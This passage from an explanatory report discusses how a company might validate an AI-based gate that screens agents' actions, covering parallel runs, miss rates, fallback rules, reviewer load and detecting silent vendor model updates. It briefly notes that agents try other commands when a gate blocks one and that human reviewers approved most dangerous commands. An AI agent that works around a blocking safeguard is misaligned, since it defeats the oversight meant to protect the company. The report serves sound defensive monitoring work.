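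A parallel run doesn't reveal harmful actions that both versions allow, and there may be many of these if both run on similar models. It also can't show what agents would have done under the new version, because when the old gate blocks a command, the agent tries something else. The company could therefore release the new gate to a few teams first and sample their sessions more heavily.

### When the gate fails validation

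Suppose the new version misses 14 of the 300 severe actions, six more than the limit. The company can keep the old version unless the vendor has retired the model it runs on or a new agent has made its test results obsolete.

For a model with significant deficiencies, the Prudential Regulation Authority suggests allowing its use only under strict controls or banning it for particular purposes. Exceptions should be temporary and have the support of senior management. The company can agree on its fallback rules in advance, to apply in this order:

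1. Go back to the last gate that passed, together with the agent version it was tested on.
2. If that isn't possible, use fixed rules to block the kinds of action that the gate misjudges, and let a person approve exceptions.
3. If fixed rules can't recognise those actions, remove the agents' access to the data or tools involved.
4. If nobody can tell which actions are affected, stop all unattended runs.

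The company shouldn't send every action to people. At 100,000 actions a month, reviewers would face about 5,000 requests every working day, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A rule that produced 500 requests a month would give reviewers 25 a day. Ahmadi Achachlouei keeps a workflow without language models running at all times, as a fallback and a standard of comparison. Keeping the fixed rules running beside the gate serves the same purposes and lets the company confirm that they work before it needs them.

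A temporary patch, such as a lower threshold for one tool, is often reasonable. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to report results with and without such adjustments, and to decide when to remove them. If the team keeps patching the same fault, the design is probably wrong and they should rebuild that part of the gate.

### Whether validation can keep up

The main objection to a plan like this is that AI models change faster than anyone can validate them. Aldridge and Krawciw share Sharma's concern that the older methods rely on a model staying the same between reviews. The company's own figures support this concern, because it needs about a year of sampling to estimate the misses in the gate's middle band and may replace the gate's model several times in that year.

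But most of the plan is much faster than that, and a gate doesn't have to change whenever a better model appears. The validator can rerun recorded cases overnight, and a parallel run takes a month. If the new gate is worth $6,000 a month more than the old one, waiting a month for the results costs $6,000, a modest price for finding out that a new version misses severe actions. The validator can then use the yearly figure to check whether the test cases resemble real failures.

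This reply is less convincing for changes that the company doesn't control. A vendor may update the gate's model without notice. The company could detect this by giving the gate the same 200 recorded actions every night. If two verdicts normally change from one night to the next, and one night 15 do, the model has probably changed. Developers will also want to use a new agent on the day it comes out. The company could let them, but limit the agent to things the company can restore until the tests are finished.

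Aldridge and Krawciw propose making validation more continuous by having firms measure regret, the loss from acting on estimated costs instead of actual ones. They show that regret cannot exceed the covariance between costs and decisions, a measure of how closely the two move together. A firm can calculate this covariance from its records without access to the model's internals. But they demonstrated the method only on synthetic data, and it requires the actual costs. A trading firm learns those quickly, but the company may not learn the cost of a gate's miss for months, so it would still need people to label actions.

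Ahmadi Achachlouei suggests turning each new finding into an automatic check wherever possible, which frees validators to look for unfamiliar failures. That proposal is also at an early stage and has been tested on scripted programs but not on a real AI agent.

Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before anyone tests the updated system. An operator with time to recheck 30% of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the badly damaged ones by following the model's ranking than by using simpler selection methods. Duan recommends using the ranking to decide which probes to check first, not to replace the checks.

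None of these methods produces more real harmful actions to learn from. The company could get its yearly estimate sooner by reviewing all 8,000 middle-band actions every month. That would find about 16 misses, but it would take about 1,300 hours and cost $80,000, which is more than all 100 harmful actions would cost without a gate.
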